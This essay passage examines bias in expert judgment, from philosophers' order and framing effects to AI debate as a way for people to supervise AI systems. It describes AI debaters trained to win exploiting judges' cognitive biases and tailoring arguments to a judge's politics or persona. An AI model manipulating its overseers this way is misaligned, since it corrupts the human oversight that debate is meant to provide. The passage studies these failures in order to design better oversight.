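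The order also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of problems to reinforce this effect, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers' skill shows up mainly in finding principles to justify judgments they have already made. This resembles the theory that good reasoners are better at defending their side, although the philosophers had no side to defend here.

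The finding about principles has not replicated well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Among the philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. But order again affected judgments about the cases themselves, and this effect was not significantly smaller among philosophers than among the other academics.

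The second study also tested the effect of wording. In one problem, a disease threatens 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, while Program B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. On average, both save 200. Other participants read the same outcomes described as deaths, with 600 people dying under Program A. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32% when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

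Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce either effect. Neither effect was smaller among participants who specialized in ethics, already knew the problems, or claimed expertise on them.

Some philosophers doubt that these shifts are mistakes. David Mandel argues that "200 people will be saved" can naturally mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" at least 600, so it makes sense to prefer the safe program under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem participants saw as on the first, but answers to the second were closer to an even split.

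Regina Rini raised a different objection to the first study. She argued that a philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember her answer, so those who shifted may have been those without a settled view. Participants in the second study were therefore asked whether their opinions had been stable beforehand. Philosophers who said yes were affected just as much. Rini has replied that professionals may be reluctant to admit to unstable opinions, so the question may not have separated philosophers with settled views from those without.

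Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found slightly better results for the experts. They tested five effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. The overall effect was smaller among the philosophers, but not significantly. In one problem, a man can save five swimmers by making a noise that diverts a shark toward a fisherman. Laypeople were swayed by whether the question mentioned the swimmers' survival or the fisherman's death, and philosophers were not. Wiegmann acknowledged in the comments that this result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of effects tested.

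Moral training therefore seems to give little general protection against irrelevant details. This is what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since philosophers never learn whether they have answered a trolley problem wrongly. But this doesn't show that moral philosophers are politically biased. Court judges were swayed by sympathy and hardly at all by party, so people can be influenced by one irrelevant factor and resist another. Researchers could test philosophers for political bias by showing them an argument about, say, conscientious objection and randomly varying which party supports it.

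### How AI debate works and who should decide it

Questions that mix facts and values also come up when people supervise AI. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems give opposing answers to a question and take turns arguing. A person, the debate judge, then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the systems to win debates, much as they would train them to win at Go. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the best way to win would be to be honest.

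In an example from Irving and Askell, someone asks two AI systems where to go on vacation. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler might not have thought of either point but can follow both.

Computers can check some work without human help, such as a formal mathematical proof, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that many other tasks are too subjective or loosely defined for that. Its example is an AI agent carrying out a research project in the quantitative social sciences, which even an expert would find hard to evaluate directly. The 71 teams that reached different conclusions about immigration from the same data show how many choices such a project leaves to the researcher.

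Irving and Askell suspect that AI debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who gives up a bias once someone points it out will do better with debate than without it. But if she accepts weak evidence for whatever her side believes, a system that has learned to win will supply that evidence. There may be a threshold of judge ability above which debate works and below which it makes things worse, though they call this only an intuition.

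"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" does not assume that experts judge arguments well enough for debate to work. It distinguishes knowledge of a subject from skill at evaluating arguments, and notes that although expertise seems to reduce some biases, expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Its proposal for finding good judges draws on Philip Tetlock's later forecasting research, which identified amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Developers might find "superjudges" in the same way, by comparing people's verdicts with known answers, expert opinion or the verdicts of people who had more time.

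This would work only if skill at judging debates carries over from one subject to another, which Irving and Askell consider an open question. If it does not, a good record on debates about medicine would be little evidence of how well someone judges debates about immigration. Value questions also have no known answers to compare verdicts with. Changing the side associated with an argument would at least reveal inconsistency, but it would not show whether a consistent debate judge has good values.

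### Debate judges with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans online as debate judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The debate judges decided whether specific claims about the disease were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Scientific articles had established the answers. Each debate judge gave a first answer, questioned two AI debaters over three rounds, and then answered again.

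For comparison, the same people took part in "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for an answer that is right half the time. The table shows how often they were correct before and after each procedure.

| Prior views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

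Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. The abstract reports gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones, but these figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, and the 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant. The contrast between the groups comes mostly from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, describes earlier research in which more capable consultants won more agreement and so made the final answers less accurate.

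Equal accuracy is encouraging but does not rule out an identity effect. Suppose each group gets 85% of claims right when the truth suits its side and 55% when it doesn't. If the claims are evenly divided, both groups will be right 70% of the time, about what Rahman and colleagues found, even though each strongly favors its own side. To detect this, the researchers would have to report accuracy separately for welcome and unwelcome answers. They also selected people by their beliefs about COVID-19, so any such difference could be confirmation bias rather than loyalty to a group.

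A later study found a larger improvement on the questions people had debated but no reliable improvement on others. By design, about half of the debate judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) started with a correct general belief and the rest with an incorrect one. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper says the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But the p-value for that rise was 1.0, so the data give no reason to think it was more than chance.

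Knowing about a bias may not be enough to resist it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater argued a case designed to exploit a cognitive bias. Of the 13 debate judges who alluded to a bias when explaining their decision, 8 sided with that debater anyway, about the same rate as the other judges. Judges who looked for inconsistencies seemed to do better, with only 2 of 8 siding with that debater, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight people are too few to rely on, but the result suggests that giving debate judges something specific to check may help more than warning them about bias. The study did not test political biases, so it does not show whether vigilance helps against them.

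The closest research on value questions is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which held debates on subjective and moral questions with no agreed answer. The judges were AIs with assigned personas, some chosen to disagree with a debater's beliefs. When debaters could choose a position, they tended to pick the one that matched the judge's persona. A debater that knows a human judge's politics may likewise argue for what that judge wants to hear.

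No study appears to have tested court judges, physicians or other professionals as judges of AI debates. Any conclusion about how they would do has to combine research on professionals doing other tasks with research on AI debate judges who were not selected for their profession.

### A court judge and a debate about immigration

Suppose a government asks an AI system whether it should give legal status to immigrants who have lived in the country unlawfully for ten years. One AI debater argues for the policy and another against it, and the person who decides is an experienced court judge. Her training covers some parts of the debate much better than others:

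| Part of the debate | What her training offers | Evidence about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Does current law let the government do this without new legislation? | Prototypes, precedents and rules of interpretation | Court judges showed little favoritism in hypothetical cases, though judges of different parties rule differently in real immigration appeals |
| Has a debater dodged a question or misquoted a source? | Years of practice with opposing lawyers | Untested outside legal questions |
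| Would the policy lower wages or attract more unlawful immigration? | Little, unless she has handled similar evidence | Court judges were divided by worldview over climate change and other dangers |
| Is it fair to people who waited for a visa? | No rule that settles the matter | No direct test on court judges |

She is best prepared for the first part, although her verdict may still reflect her legal philosophy. On the second part, she may notice evasions that a layperson would miss. If the broad version of acquired neutrality is right, she will also resist bias on this part and on the evidence about wages, but the 2016 experiment gave that version little support.

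A court judge has no special authority on fairness, though the public may think she does. *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* (Schmittat and Burgmer, 2020) reports that laypeople suggested professional judges as an example of moral experts. The judges who were asked did not claim the qualities that laypeople expect of a moral expert, and they did not strongly believe that moral expertise exists. A government that chose a court judge for her reputation for fairness might therefore win more public trust for her verdict on values than she would think it deserves.

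A single verdict doesn't show how much the judge relied on the law and how much on her own values. If she finds the legal arguments evenly balanced, her views on wages and fairness will decide the debate, but the government will still receive what looks like a judicial opinion. Training the debaters to win makes this more likely, because it rewards them for focusing on the issues where she is easiest to persuade. If she resists appeals to her politics on the statute but not on wages, they will focus on wages.

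We could test for bias by giving the same debate to many court judges. Suppose that the case against the policy rests on the claim that a country owes more to its own low-paid workers than to newcomers. Half of the court judges read that a labor union makes this argument, and half that a conservative border-security group does. The shares who side with it might look like this:

| Court judges | Labor union | Border-security group |
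|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 40% | 30% |
| Conservative | 65% | 75% |

In this invented example, conservatives are on average 35 points more likely than liberals to accept the argument. That gap may simply reflect different values. The bias is the 10 points by which each group moves toward its own side when the label changes.

### Mixed panels, hidden labels and separate questions

Panels could correct for some individual errors. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns majority votes among people who make mistakes independently. If each of five debate judges is right 70% of the time, as in Rahman's study, their majority will be right about 84% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time. People with the same politics tend to make the same mistakes, so five of them may be little better than one. Mixing their politics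 makes their mistakes more independent, which is also why combining research teams with different views can reduce bias in science.

The court records give modest support to mixed panels, since a single judge from the other party seems to restrain two colleagues, at least when the lone judge is a Republican. This shows that mixing changes verdicts, but not that it makes them more accurate. The theorem does not apply to pure value questions. If three liberals outvote two conservatives on what is fair to people waiting for visas, the result reflects who was on the panel. Reporting the vote and the reasons would be more honest than declaring a winner. Irving and Askell suggest that when a question depends on disagreements between people, an AI system should choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the matter to further human discussion, though they admit that some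 decisions can't wait.

There is better evidence for hiding party labels. Ideology had less influence on ratings of the ivermectin trial when the drug's name was hidden, although the result for physicians alone was inconclusive. Developers could likewise remove the names of parties, politicians and campaign groups from a debate before anyone judges it. In the example, they could hide the names of the labor union and the border-security group, but judges would still know which party wants to give unlawful immigrants legal status.

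Developers could also hide the debate judge's politics from the debaters, to keep them from tailoring their arguments to it. Rahman and colleagues tried something like this with AI judges that imitated the study's human participants. Accuracy was 77.3% when the debaters did not know the judge's persona and 78.5% when they did, so hiding it made almost no difference. But those debates were about factual claims, and the debaters could cite source documents. Tailoring may matter more where there is no right answer and little evidence.

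A third remedy is to split the debate into separate questions. Economists could decide what the policy would do to wages, the court judge could decide whether it is lawful, and a broader panel could weigh fairness. The evidence for this is indirect. In the death penalty experiment, court judges' opinions affected whether they thought research should be decisive but not whether they would admit it. This suggests that narrow questions with a professional standard are less prone to bias. But assigning each question to a specialist will not help if the specialists are biased too, as some research on scientists suggests.

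Irving and Askell argue that facts and values are too entangled to separate cleanly when building AI models, and the same is true of ordinary debates. Whether immigration puts a "burden" on hospitals depends both on the number of patients and on whether treating them is a burden or simply what hospitals are for. One partial solution is to ask the panel conditional questions before telling it what the economists found, such as which policy it would prefer if wages fell by 2% and which if they did not change. Its members would then have less reason to distort the facts, because they would not be deciding what the facts are. The experiments on philosophers suggest varying the order of the questions between panel members, since the first answer may influence the next.

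It would be simpler to pick people who are not biased in the first place, but this would take a lot of testing. To measure one candidate's bias to within 10 percentage points either way, developers would need about 190 debates with her own side's label on an argument and 190 with the other side's, all of them debates she could decide for either side. At 11 minutes each, the average in Rahman's study, she would spend about 70 hours judging. Testing a whole profession would be much easier, because 380 court judges could each decide one debate.
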